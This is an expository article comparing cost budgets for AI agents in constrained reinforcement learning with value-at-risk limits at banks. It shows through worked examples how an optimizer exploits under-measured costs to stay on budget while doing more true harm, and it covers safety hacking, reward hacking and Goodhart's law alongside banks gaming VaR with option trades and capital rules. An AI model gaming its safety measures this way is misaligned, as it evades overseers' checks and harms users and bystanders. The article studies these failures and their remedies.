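# How optimizers game numeric safety budgets, with evidence from bank risk limits

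## Cost budgets for AI agents and value-at-risk limits for traders

A cost budget is a fixed cap on the measured cost that an AI agent may incur while it maximizes reward. Developers set these budgets to limit harm, such as collisions by a robot or dangerous answers from a chatbot. But the measured cost is only an estimate of the harm, so an agent can stay within budget either by doing less harm or by doing harm that the measurement leaves out.

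Banks have used a similar arrangement for decades. A trading desk tries to earn as much profit as it can while keeping its value at risk (VaR), a statistical estimate of its possible losses, under a limit. Investigators have documented in detail how such limits failed to contain losses. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for example, examines the bank's loss of at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012.

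For both AI agents and traders, the *true cost* is the harm or exposure that a budget exists to cap, and the *measured cost* is the number compared with the budget. *Under-measurement* means the measured cost of an action or position is below its true cost. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto study one result of under-measurement in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026). Their systems draw many candidate answers from a language model, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The researchers call it "safety hacking" when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

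### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, and its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, and a threshold d for its total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and state the problem as follows:

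maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under the policy and J_C(π) is the expected sum of costs. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways an episode could go. Many versions multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own threshold.

The formula uses the measured cost, not the true cost, so the model describes safety only as well as the cost function that a developer writes or trains. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a count as the cost function in its robot simulations. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and in the running tasks each step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. With d = 25, a policy may average at most 25 speeding steps per episode.

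The cost is harder to define for language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot using a learned reward model, which estimates how helpful people would find an answer, and a learned cost model, which estimates how harmful it is. The budget caps the cost model's expected output, so the measured cost is a neural network's prediction and includes any errors the network makes.

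### How training puts a price on cost

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the cap into a penalty. Developers form the Lagrangian, an expression that combines the goal and the constraint:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of measured cost, and it cannot go below zero. Training alternates between improving the policy on the penalized per-step reward, r − λc, and updating the penalty by the rule λ ← λ + α (J_C(π) − d), where α is a small step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under budget.

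As an invented example, suppose that the best reward an agent can earn at an expected cost of c is 40√c, that the budget is 25, and that α is 0.02. At a penalty of 2, the agent does best at a cost of 100, since each further unit of cost would earn less than 2 in reward. That cost is 75 over budget, so the penalty rises by 1.5, to 3.5, and the agent's best cost falls to about 33. The next update raises the penalty to about 3.65, and the cost falls to about 30. The penalty eventually settles at 4 and the cost at 25, exactly the budget. One more unit of budget would then raise the reward by about 4, from 200 to 204, which is why the multiplier is also the price of the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues also call it a "price". A high price means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to stay within the cap.

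According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the loop is attractive in practice because any ordinary reinforcement learning method can train the policy on the penalized reward. In theory, with unlimited data, the procedure converges to the best policy that respects the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this guarantee no longer holds when neural networks approximate the policy and its values. On a navigation task with a budget of 25, three standard algorithms that aim to keep expected cost within budget ended with average costs between 47 and 52. A fourth reduced its average cost to 19 but hardly performed the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the others.

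The developer can detect this kind of overspending by seeing a measured cost of 47 against a budget of 25, but under-measurement gives no such warning. The penalty depends only on the gap between J_C(π) and d, so λ does not respond if the true cost doubles while the measured cost stays the same.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. Every VaR figure has a time horizon and a confidence level. A one-day 95% VaR of $4 million means that the portfolio should lose more than $4 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how much more the portfolio could lose on those days.

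A common way to compute it is historical simulation. The bank takes the positions it holds today and recalculates what they would have gained or lost under the market moves of each day in some past period. Suppose that a desk does this for the last 20 trading days and gets these losses, in millions of dollars, with gains as negative numbers:

1, −2, 3, 0, −1, 4, −3, 2, −1, 1, 9, −2, −4, 3, −1, 2, −2, 1, −3, −1

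The worst losses are $9 million, $4 million, $3 million and $3 million. Only one of the 20 days has a loss above $4 million, so the 95% VaR is $4 million. A real calculation works the same way but uses far more days.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over a specified share of the worst outcomes. The worst tenth of these 20 days is the two days with losses of $9 million and $4 million, so ES is $6.5 million.

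Figures labeled "VaR" can be calculated in different ways. JPMorgan reported a one-day 95% VaR based on the previous 12 months of data and expected losses to exceed it 12 or 13 times a year. But a federal bank examiner told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank calculated it by averaging the worst 33 of the last 264 days, or the worst eighth. This tail average almost exactly equals the 95% VaR if losses follow a bell curve, but the two can differ if they don't.

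### Trading limits and capital requirements

A risk limit is a cap on a desk's or bank's risk, as measured by a number such as VaR. If the desk in the example has a VaR limit of $5 million, it has $1 million to spare and could enlarge every position by a quarter. At JPMorgan, the chief executive and the chief risk officer set the limits for the whole bank, and each business unit's head and risk staff developed the unit's own limits. In January 2012, the bankwide VaR limit was $125 million, and the limit for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess deposits, was $95 million.

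Such a limit can be enforced less strictly than it is written. An internal JPMorgan presentation required a unit over its limit to cut its exposure immediately, unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a breach was supposed to lead to a conversation. The CMDP formula also treats the cap as absolute, while the training loop only increases the penalty for exceeding it.

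Regulators use the risk number differently, to set how much regulatory capital a bank must hold. This capital absorbs losses and comes mainly from shareholders and retained earnings. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are the bank's assets scaled by their measured risk. JPMorgan's models for calculating RWA used a VaR with a ten-day horizon and 99% confidence. A higher VaR raised RWA and therefore the capital requirement. If the required ratio is 8 percent, a bank that lowers its RWA by $10 billion needs $800 million less capital.

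A trading limit resembles the threshold d. A capital requirement resembles the multiplier λ, because a bank can take on more measured risk if it has the capital to back it. Both create an incentive to lower measured risk, and the easiest way to do that may not be to take less actual risk.

Banks build many of these models themselves. In 2012, U.S. regulators prescribed what a capital model had to contain and had to approve it before use, but they did not impose a particular model. VaR models used only for a bank's internal limits needed no approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal supervisor of JPMorgan's banks. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, an international standard that national authorities write into their own law, now requires banks with approved internal models to compute capital from expected shortfall (ES) instead of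 VaR. Supervisors approve those models desk by desk, and every bank that uses one must also calculate its requirement by a standardized formula. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still leaves banks "flexibility in devising the precise nature" of their ES models, subject to minimum standards.

A position's size can be measured without a risk model, for example by its notional, or face value. For a derivative (a contract whose value depends on some other asset), the notional is the number of underlying units times the market price of each. Two positions with the same notional can have very different VaRs, and a desk's notional can grow while its VaR falls.

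### Trader and agent compared

| | AI agent under a cost budget | Trading desk under a VaR limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | A policy in training | Traders and their managers |
| Reward | Task score or a learned reward model | Trading profit, and the pay that follows from it |
| Measured cost | Expected total of a cost function | VaR of the current positions |
| Limit | The threshold d | A dollar limit on VaR, plus capital that rises with measured risk |
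| Who computes the measure | Developers, through a cost function or cost model | The bank's own analysts, with supervisors' approval for capital models |
| Who bears the loss | Users, bystanders and the company that deploys the agent | Shareholders first, then possibly depositors and taxpayers |

Unlike AI agents, bank staff have pay and careers that affect how much risk they take. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that incentive pay for two of the three key employees behind JPMorgan's 2012 losses moved with the portfolio's profits, though the third man's pay did not follow the same pattern. The bank later fired all three and recovered roughly two years' compensation from each. A bonus gives a trader a reason to take more risk than the bank's owners would want, and the prospect of dismissal gives a reason to take less. Neither incentive is part of a constrained Markov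 decision process (CMDP), where the agent maximizes exactly the reward it receives.

A bank can also lobby to change how its risk is measured. Its staff can argue with supervisors, commission a new model and press the reviewers to hurry. JPMorgan later acknowledged some evidence that such pressure had sped up the review of a VaR model in early 2012. The agent in a CMDP cannot do this, because the cost function is a fixed part of the problem. Evidence from banks therefore applies best to agents where traders chose positions whose risk the measure understated, much as an agent chooses actions under a fixed cost function, and less directly where staff persuaded others to adopt a new measure.

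### Where a budget can fail

The statistic may be a poor summary of the harm. In the 20-day example, raising the worst loss from $9 million to $90 million would leave the 95% VaR at $4 million. A limit on expected cost also allows an agent to go far over the threshold on some occasions if it stays far enough under on others. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents that handle many separate requests, where a cap on expected cost does not directly express the requirement that each request comply.

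A sound statistic can still omit some risks. In its annual report for 2011, JPMorgan described its VaR as including "the majority of its material market risks", so it left some out. The bank also assumed that the past 12 months of market moves were a fair guide to the near future, so a danger absent from those months had no effect on the number. The speed cost in the robot tasks also omits some risk, because it is 1 for any step above the threshold, no matter how far above, although a fall at a higher speed would presumably do more damage.

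The timing of measurement also matters. Banks report their market risk to supervisors at intervals, quarterly in most countries, but the risk can change by the hour. The Basel Committee requires banks to meet their capital requirements continuously, including at the close of each business day, and warns them not to "window-dress" by showing much smaller positions on reporting dates. An agent's cost budget likewise covers only a defined episode, so it does not count harm that occurs after the episode ends.

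The last weak point is control of the model that measures cost. Someone who can halve the measured cost of every position can in effect double a budget of 25 without changing the limit, and anyone who checks only whether the desk is under its limit will see nothing unusual.

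## Why maximizing reward uses up the budget where cost is under-measured

An agent can get around a cost budget without tampering with the model that measures cost. If the model understates the cost of some actions more than others, maximizing reward alone pushes the agent toward those actions.

### Reward per unit of measured cost

Suppose that an agent can do any amount of several activities. One unit of activity i earns reward r_i, has true cost c_i and adds m_i to the measured cost. If x_i is the amount of activity i and B is the budget, the agent's problem is:

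maximize Σ r_i x_i subject to Σ m_i x_i ≤ B

The true cost does not appear in this problem. If the agent moves one unit of budget from activity j to activity i, it loses r_j/m_j in reward and gains r_i/m_i, so the move increases its total reward whenever r_i/m_i is higher. The agent therefore puts the whole budget into the activity with the highest r/m. The total true cost is then B × c/m, where c and m are that activity's true and measured costs. If its true cost is three times its measured cost, the agent does three times the harm that the budget was meant to allow.

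Now suppose that reward is proportional to true cost, so that r = kc for some constant k. This is roughly true in financial markets, because investors demand higher returns for more risk, and it is plausible for a robot that works faster by taking more chances. Then r/m = k × c/m. Since k is the same for every activity, ranking by r/m is the same as ranking by c/m, so the agent chooses the most under-measured activity first. If measurement were accurate, every activity would have the same ratio, k, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

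A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has the same structure. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that total reward and total cost in a finite CMDP are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies correspond to the amounts x_i. The agent can't vary them independently, because it has to pass through some states to reach others, so an "activity" in a CMDP is a whole course of behavior rather than a single action.

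### A worked example

Let the budget be 10, and let activities A and B differ only in their measured cost.

| | Activity A | Activity B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per unit | 1 | 1 |
| True cost per unit | 1 | 1 |
| Measured cost per unit | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reward per unit of measured cost | 1 | 5 |
| Units that use up the budget | 10 | 50 |
| True cost of those units | 10 | 50 |

The agent does 50 units of B. The measured cost is 10, exactly on budget, and the true cost is 50. Ten units of A would have had the same measured cost, so the only visible difference is the reward, which is 50 instead of 10.

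The overspending grows as B's measured cost shrinks. At a measured cost of 0.1 per unit, the agent does 100 units of B, and at 0.01 it does 1,000. At zero, the budget places no limit on B, and the agent stops only when it runs out of time, money or opportunities. UBS's "super senior" mortgage holdings before 2007 came close to this case, because the bank's risk measures scored them as almost riskless.

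A and B are equally harmful per unit of reward, but the agent can also end up choosing a more harmful activity. Suppose a third activity has a reward of 0.8, a true cost of 2 and a measured cost of 0.1. Its reward per unit of measured cost is 8, so the agent switches from B to 100 units of this activity, for a reward of 80 and a true cost of 200. If costs were measured accurately, the activity would rank last, with a reward of 0.4 per unit of cost.

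Replacing the cap with a penalty does not help. An agent with the penalized reward r − λm values a unit of A at 1 − λ and a unit of B at 1 − 0.2λ, because only a fifth of B's harm is measured. At λ = 2, A is worth −1 and B is worth 0.6, although B would also be worth −1 if the penalty applied to all of its harm. As λ rises from zero, the agent gives up A, whose harm is measured correctly, at λ = 1 but keeps doing B until λ = 5.

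### Bonds with the same capital charge

Capital requirements work like such a penalty, and regulators often apply one charge to a whole category of assets. Within a category, m is constant, so ranking by r/m means ranking by yield, the promised return on a bond, and higher yields usually come with higher risk.

Becker and Ivashina (2012), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, looked for this pattern among U.S. insurance companies. Insurers needed $0.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A or better, and $0.96 for every $100 of bonds rated BBB. The researchers compared insurers with pension funds and mutual funds, which did not face these requirements. Before the financial crisis, insurers owned 63% of the lowest-yielding quarter of the bonds that the three groups held in these two categories, and 86% of the highest-yielding quarter. The bonds that insurers preferred were more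 volatile and did not earn better returns, so the insurers were not just picking underpriced bonds.

German banks did something similar with asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as mortgages. *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework* (Efing, 2016) studied the banks' individual holdings from 2007 to 2012. Among securities with the same risk weight, an extra percentage point of yield almost doubled the chance that a bank near the minimum capital ratio would buy. These banks bought securities that yielded 0.25 percentage points more and required 4.8 cents less capital per euro than those bought by banks with plenty of capital. By Efing's rough estimate, their purchases promised about four times the return on required capital. More of the loans behind these securities were delinquent nine months later, which suggests that the extra yield was payment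 for real risk.

Efing concedes that this correlation does not prove that the capital rules caused the behavior, since weak banks might gamble for other reasons, such as their owners having little left to lose. But in that case, a bank's plain ratio of equity to assets, with no risk weights, should have predicted the behavior at least as well as its regulatory ratio did. The plain ratio predicted it less well.

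### Errors that average zero

A developer who uses an imprecise cost measure can't rely on overestimates and underestimates to cancel out, because an agent that maximizes reward favors activities whose cost is underestimated. Suppose that three activities each have a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1 per unit, but measured costs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The errors average zero. An agent that did equal amounts of each would reach a budget of 10 after 10 units in total, with a true cost of 10. A maximizer does only the first activity, where the error is −0.5, so it completes 20 units within the same budget, with a true cost of 20.

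Random noise has the same effect. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) describes an investment manager who estimates the volatility of two assets from ten periods of returns and buys the one that looks safer. Both assets have a true volatility of 10%, but over many simulated trials, the manager's estimate for the chosen asset averages 8.7%. An investor who always buys the first asset also makes errors, but without this bias. In half the trials, the two investors own the same asset and see the same data, but only the manager should adjust the estimate upward.

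Larger portfolios make the problem worse because an optimizer can combine many small errors. Shepard calculates that with 500 assets and four years of daily returns, the forecast volatility of an optimized portfolio should be doubled. He also tested this on large U.S. stocks over the ten years to April 2009. Optimized portfolios were more volatile than forecast in every setting he tried, while random portfolios of the same stocks did not show this bias.

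Decision theorists call the effect the optimizer's curse when it concerns estimates of value. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler with three options whose true values are all zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the best-looking of K candidates:

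expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. Any average error that all the candidates share has to be added to the formula's result. In the three-option example, h² is 0, σ is 1 and κ_K is 0.85. For 10 candidates κ_K is about 1.54, and for 100 it is about 2.51. The same arithmetic applies to costs with the sign reversed, so the lowest of many noisy cost estimates is too low on average, and the error grows with the number of options.

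In reinforcement learning this bias can enter during training. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the future cost of each action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that when the agent is over budget, training favors the action with the lowest estimate. If the estimates contain noise ε that averages zero, then

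E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

where Q is the true future cost and the minimum is over actions. The algorithm then uses the low estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, so the error spreads. Gao and colleagues found this underestimation in two standard methods, and *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found it in a third. The latter's remedy is to train against an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate of the cost.

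### Selection without intent

The agent can do this without knowing the true cost c or trying to evade the budget, because it compares only r and m. Wahi (2026) makes the same point about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*: an optimizer need not represent a flaw in its evaluator, because repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate on the flaw. If dangerous activities earn more reward, an agent that looks for high reward at low measured cost will find the dangerous activities that the measure misses.

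People sometimes exploit a measure knowingly. Efing found that banks short of capital were especially likely to buy securities whose ratings understated the risk implied by their yields, and he interprets this as an informed choice by at least some of those banks. But Shepard's manager sincerely tries to reduce risk and still understates it. The risk numbers may therefore be wrong even if an investigation finds no deception.

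### Budgets that do not bind

A budget binds when the agent would do more if the budget were larger. Otherwise the price of the budget is zero and the agent ranks activities by r alone, so a low measured cost gives an activity no advantage. For example, if only 4 units of A and 4 units of B are available, doing all 8 has a measured cost of 4.8, and the agent does them all, as it would with no budget.

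The financial evidence fits this prediction. Efing found that banks with capital ratios above 17%, against a required 8%, did not favor higher-yield securities among those with the same risk weight. Becker and Ivashina found that insurers with the most binding capital requirements had the strongest preference for yield.

Unused budget is still weak evidence of safety, because under-measuring costs can leave budget unused. If an agent can do only activity B and 30 units of it are available, doing all 30 has a measured cost of 6 and a true cost of 30. The agent leaves 4 of its budget of 10 unused, but with accurate measurement the budget would have stopped it at a true cost of 10.

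### A penalty that rises without end

So far the agent has used the same number that the overseer checks. A developer could instead compare the real harm with the budget and raise the penalty whenever the harm is over budget. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) show in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* that even this can fail.

Their system trains a team of agents mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen and what it will cost. The agents learn from predicted costs, but the system sets the penalty from the costs of real episodes. The researchers then construct a one-step problem with a budget of zero:

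| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| True cost | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted cost | 0 | 0 |

The predicted cost of the unsafe action is zero because the harmful event is rare and was missing from the data used to train the model. In training, with a penalty λ, the safe action is worth 0 − λ × 0 = 0 and the unsafe action is worth 1 − λ × 0 = 1, so the agent takes the unsafe action. The real cost is 1, which is over budget, so the penalty rises by the step size α. With α = 0.01, the penalty reaches 10 after a thousand updates. However high it rises, the agent keeps taking the unsafe action because the penalty is multiplied by a predicted cost of zero.

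The overseer in this example has a correct number and can see that something is wrong. But a penalty changes the agent's behavior only through cost differences that show up in training, and here none do. The remedy is to fix the cost model, for example by training it on the missed event.

Shmueli and Shperberg also prove that the gap between real and predicted cost depends on the model's errors averaged over the states that the real system visits, so accuracy elsewhere does not reduce the gap. In their experiments, the model underestimated cost in 17 of 18 runs, although the part that predicts each step's cost explained little of the shortfall.

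### Goodhart's law and proxy rewards

These results are a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) quotes Marilyn Strathern's common wording of it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Measured cost may closely match true cost for an agent's ordinary actions but not for the actions it takes to keep measured cost low.

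Researchers have mostly studied the law for proxy rewards, which stand in for what a designer wants. A budget fits this description because the penalized reward r − λm is a proxy for r − λc. The two differ by λ(c − m), so a given measurement error distorts the reward more as λ rises.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, and the two rewards do not rank all policies the same way, the proxy is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant. If neither is constant, some change in policy raises the proxy's expected total while lowering that of the true reward, though the theorem does not show that training will find it. When the agent can choose only from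 a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This results from the same kind of exchange as in the budget problem, because as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

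Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of those to about 7.1 and the other two fall to their minimum of zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for the fall.

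The severity also depends on how often large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless (the weak version of the law) or harmful (the strong version). If extreme errors are relatively common, an exceptionally good score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from exceptionally good behavior. Their analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for risk budgets because the activities with the highest true cost may also be the hardest to measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and describes a case where, among heavy-tailed errors, the less extreme ones do more damage.

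### When a small error does small damage

Real measures may rarely be off by a factor of five, and a small error may do little damage. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives some support for this with a geometric analysis. It finds less harm when the true and proxy rewards are closer together, and none until the angle between them is large enough to make the agent switch policies. Even a complete switch can do little harm. If B's measured cost were 0.99 instead of 0.2, the agent would still choose only B, but the total true cost would be only 10.1.

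The objection holds if the ratio of true to measured cost has a known upper bound. Suppose that c ≤ κm for every activity. Then

Σ c_i x_i ≤ κ Σ m_i x_i ≤ κB

so with κ = 1.1 and a budget of 10, the true cost cannot exceed 11. A developer who knows κ can also divide the budget by it in advance. This works even if every cost is too low by half, since halving the budget corrects the error exactly.

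But a small average error is not enough, because the bound has to hold for every activity the agent could choose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under some base policy, such as the agent's usual behavior before optimization. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. A test on ordinary behavior can therefore show a high correlation without covering the activity that the optimized agent will choose.

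A small absolute error per unit doesn't guarantee that the total true cost stays within the budget either. If an activity has a true cost of 0.06 per unit and a measured cost of 0.01, the error is only 0.05, which would hardly matter for an activity like A. But the budget of 10 allows 1,000 units, which have a true cost of 60.

Capping the amount of each activity can bound the overrun when the ratio is large. If the agent can do at most u_i units of activity i, its true cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum of (c_i − m_i)u_i over the under-measured activities. In the worked example, if only 5 units of B are available, the agent does all 5, which takes 1 unit of budget, and uses the other 9 on A. Its true cost is 14 instead of 50. The cap must count units directly, as a cap on a position's face value does, because a cap on measured cost would repeat the error. It must also cover close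 substitutes. If B had 100 variants, each capped separately at 5 units, the true cost could reach 50 again.

The length of an episode limits how far the true cost can exceed the budget, though often loosely. In Tetteh and Fleming's 1,000-step running tasks, a cost measure that was 0.05 too low at every step could let the true cost reach 75 against a budget of 25.

Shmueli and Shperberg tried to turn such a bound into a safety margin for their world model. They derived how far below the limit the predicted cost must be to guarantee that the real cost is within it. Over the 14 steps their model simulates, the margin depends on the average error in predicting cost and, far more heavily, on the average error in predicting the next state. They could not estimate the next-state error well enough from their data to get a useful margin.

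Reducing the known errors may also lead the agent to exploit the errors that remain. In 2021, U.S. regulators replaced the six bond categories for insurers with twenty, partly to stop insurers from choosing the riskiest bonds in each category. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the insurers most affected then bought more bonds with private ratings, which agencies do not publish. For bonds from the same company in the same quarter, a private rating meant a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower than a public one. Privately rated bonds also yielded almost one percentage point more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, so they offered both a higher r and a lower m. The shift was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare. On paper, the reform made the affected insurers' portfolios safer, but roughly half of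 that improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for the generous private ratings.

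## What each statistic lets through: averages, quantiles and tail averages

Even a developer or bank that knows every possible cost and its exact probability must reduce this distribution to one number to compare with the budget. Every way of doing this leaves an agent some room to game the budget. The usual choices are the average cost, a quantile such as value at risk (VaR), and a tail average such as expected shortfall (ES), which reinforcement learning researchers usually call conditional value at risk (CVaR).

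### The same costs under three statistics

| Cost | Average | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 with probability 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 with probability 0.9% | 9 | 0 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 with probability 0.9% | 9,000 | 0 | 900,000 |

An average-cost cap of 1 treats the top two rows alike, although one is a small, steady cost and the other is a rare disaster. A 99% VaR cap places no limit on the last three rows, because each of those costs occurs less than 1% of the time and so has a VaR of zero, whatever its size.

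Unlike a quantile, ES depends on the size of the losses in the tail. If a loss L has a probability of 0.9% and every other outcome has no loss, L makes up nine tenths of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the 99% ES is 0.9L.

To compare the caps directly, suppose that costs cannot be negative, that the budget is 25, and that only one event has any cost. If the event costs x and has probability q, the average cost is qx. As long as q is below 1%, the 99% ES is 100qx. The caps then allow these maximum probabilities:

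| Cost of the event | Cap on the average | Cap on 99% VaR | Cap on 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1% | 0.025% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 1% | 0.000025% |

The VaR cap is stricter than the average cap for a cost of 1,000 but 400 times looser for a cost of 1,000,000. The ES cap is the strictest in both rows. But 99% ES is an average over the worst 1% of outcomes, so a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.009% chance of losing 100,000 both have an ES of 900.

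### Selling options to lower VaR

A bank can exploit the gap in VaR with ordinary financial contracts. A put option pays its holder the amount by which an asset's price falls below a set level, called the strike. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) describes a bank that lowers its VaR with two trades. It buys a put that starts to pay just before losses reach the VaR it wants, and it sells an option with a strike just beyond its current VaR. The trades also reduce its expected profit and increase its downside risk.

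In this invented version, the bank buys one put that covers losses beyond $5 million and sells three puts that each cover losses beyond $10 million.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss before | Bought put pays | Sold puts cost | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 5 or less | 0 | 0 | 5 or less |
| Bad | 2.2% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Worst | 0.8% | 20 | 15 | 30 | 35 |

The 99% VaR falls from $10 million to $5 million, while the worst loss rises from $20 million to $35 million. If each option's price equals its expected payout, the bank pays $230,000 for the put it buys and receives $240,000 for the three it sells, a net gain of $10,000 upfront. A bank with a VaR limit of $10 million could then double the whole package, which would raise the worst loss to $70 million.

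Daníelsson notes that the bank is "perfectly within its rights" to do this, because the regulation covers only one point on the distribution of profit and loss. According to Danielsson and Zhou, banks can easily under-report VaR on purpose without breaking any rules. Daníelsson argues that ES would make the strategy impossible. In the example, the 99% ES rises, as it should, from $18 million to $29 million.

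### Coherent risk measures

VaR can also penalize diversification. Daníelsson gives an example, which he credits to Marco Avellaneda, of 100 bonds that default independently. Each bond has a 1% chance of losing $100 and otherwise gains $2. One investor buys one of each, and another buys 100 units of a single bond.

The concentrated investor gains $200 with probability 99% and loses $10,000 with probability 1%. Since the probability of loss is below 5%, the 95% VaR is minus $200, meaning a gain. The diversified investor will probably have one or two defaults, and the 95% VaR is $106, the loss from three defaults. A VaR cap therefore favors the concentrated portfolio. ES reverses the ranking, since at 95% it is about $152 for the diversified portfolio and $1,840 for the concentrated one.

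In 1999, Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all of them "coherent":

- **Monotonicity:** a portfolio that does at least as well as another in every outcome never has a higher risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a dollar of cash lowers the risk by a dollar.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
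- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling a position doubles its risk.

Unlike ES, VaR is not coherent, because it fails subadditivity, as in the bond example. Daníelsson suspects this may not matter much in practice. He cites research in which VaR and ES rank risky projects the same way far enough into the tail, though he leaves open whether 99% is far enough. But that research compares fixed projects, whereas the bank in the option example designs its position around the 99% point.

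### A cautious investor under a VaR cap

The bank in that example sets out to lower its VaR. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows that a VaR cap can increase the worst losses even when an investor is cautious and isn't trying to manipulate anything.

Their investor trades until a fixed date and maximizes the expected utility of final wealth W. The utility function is concave, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and each further dollar of loss hurts more. The VaR cap requires wealth to end above a floor F with high probability:

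P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − p

The market is complete, so the investor can buy a claim to $1 in any single state of the world. The investor therefore chooses how much wealth to have in each state, given the prices of these claims. Claims on bad states are expensive relative to those states' probability because, like insurance, they pay out when money is scarce.

In an invented example with three states, an investor starts with $100 and has logarithmic utility, so without a cap the investor spends money on the states in proportion to their probabilities. The VaR cap requires the investor to end with at least $90 with probability 99%.

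| State | Probability | Price of a $1 claim | Wealth with no cap | Wealth with VaR cap | Wealth with expected-loss cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | $0.835 | $107.8 | $104.1 | $103.2 |
| Bad | 9% | $0.135 | $66.7 | $90.0 | $90.0 |
| Worst | 1% | $0.03 | $33.3 | $32.2 | $56.7 |

With no cap, the investor spends $90, $9 and $1 on the three states. To satisfy the VaR cap, the investor must raise spending on the bad state from $9 to $12.15, which leaves less for the other two. Wealth in the worst state therefore falls from $33.3 to $32.2.

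Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds whatever the investor's preferences. The uninsured states are always the worst ones, with a total probability of exactly p. The cap counts each state only by its probability, so the investor saves the most money by not insuring the states that cost the most to insure per unit of probability. They also prove that, for a standard family of utility functions and price movements, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as large with the cap as without it.

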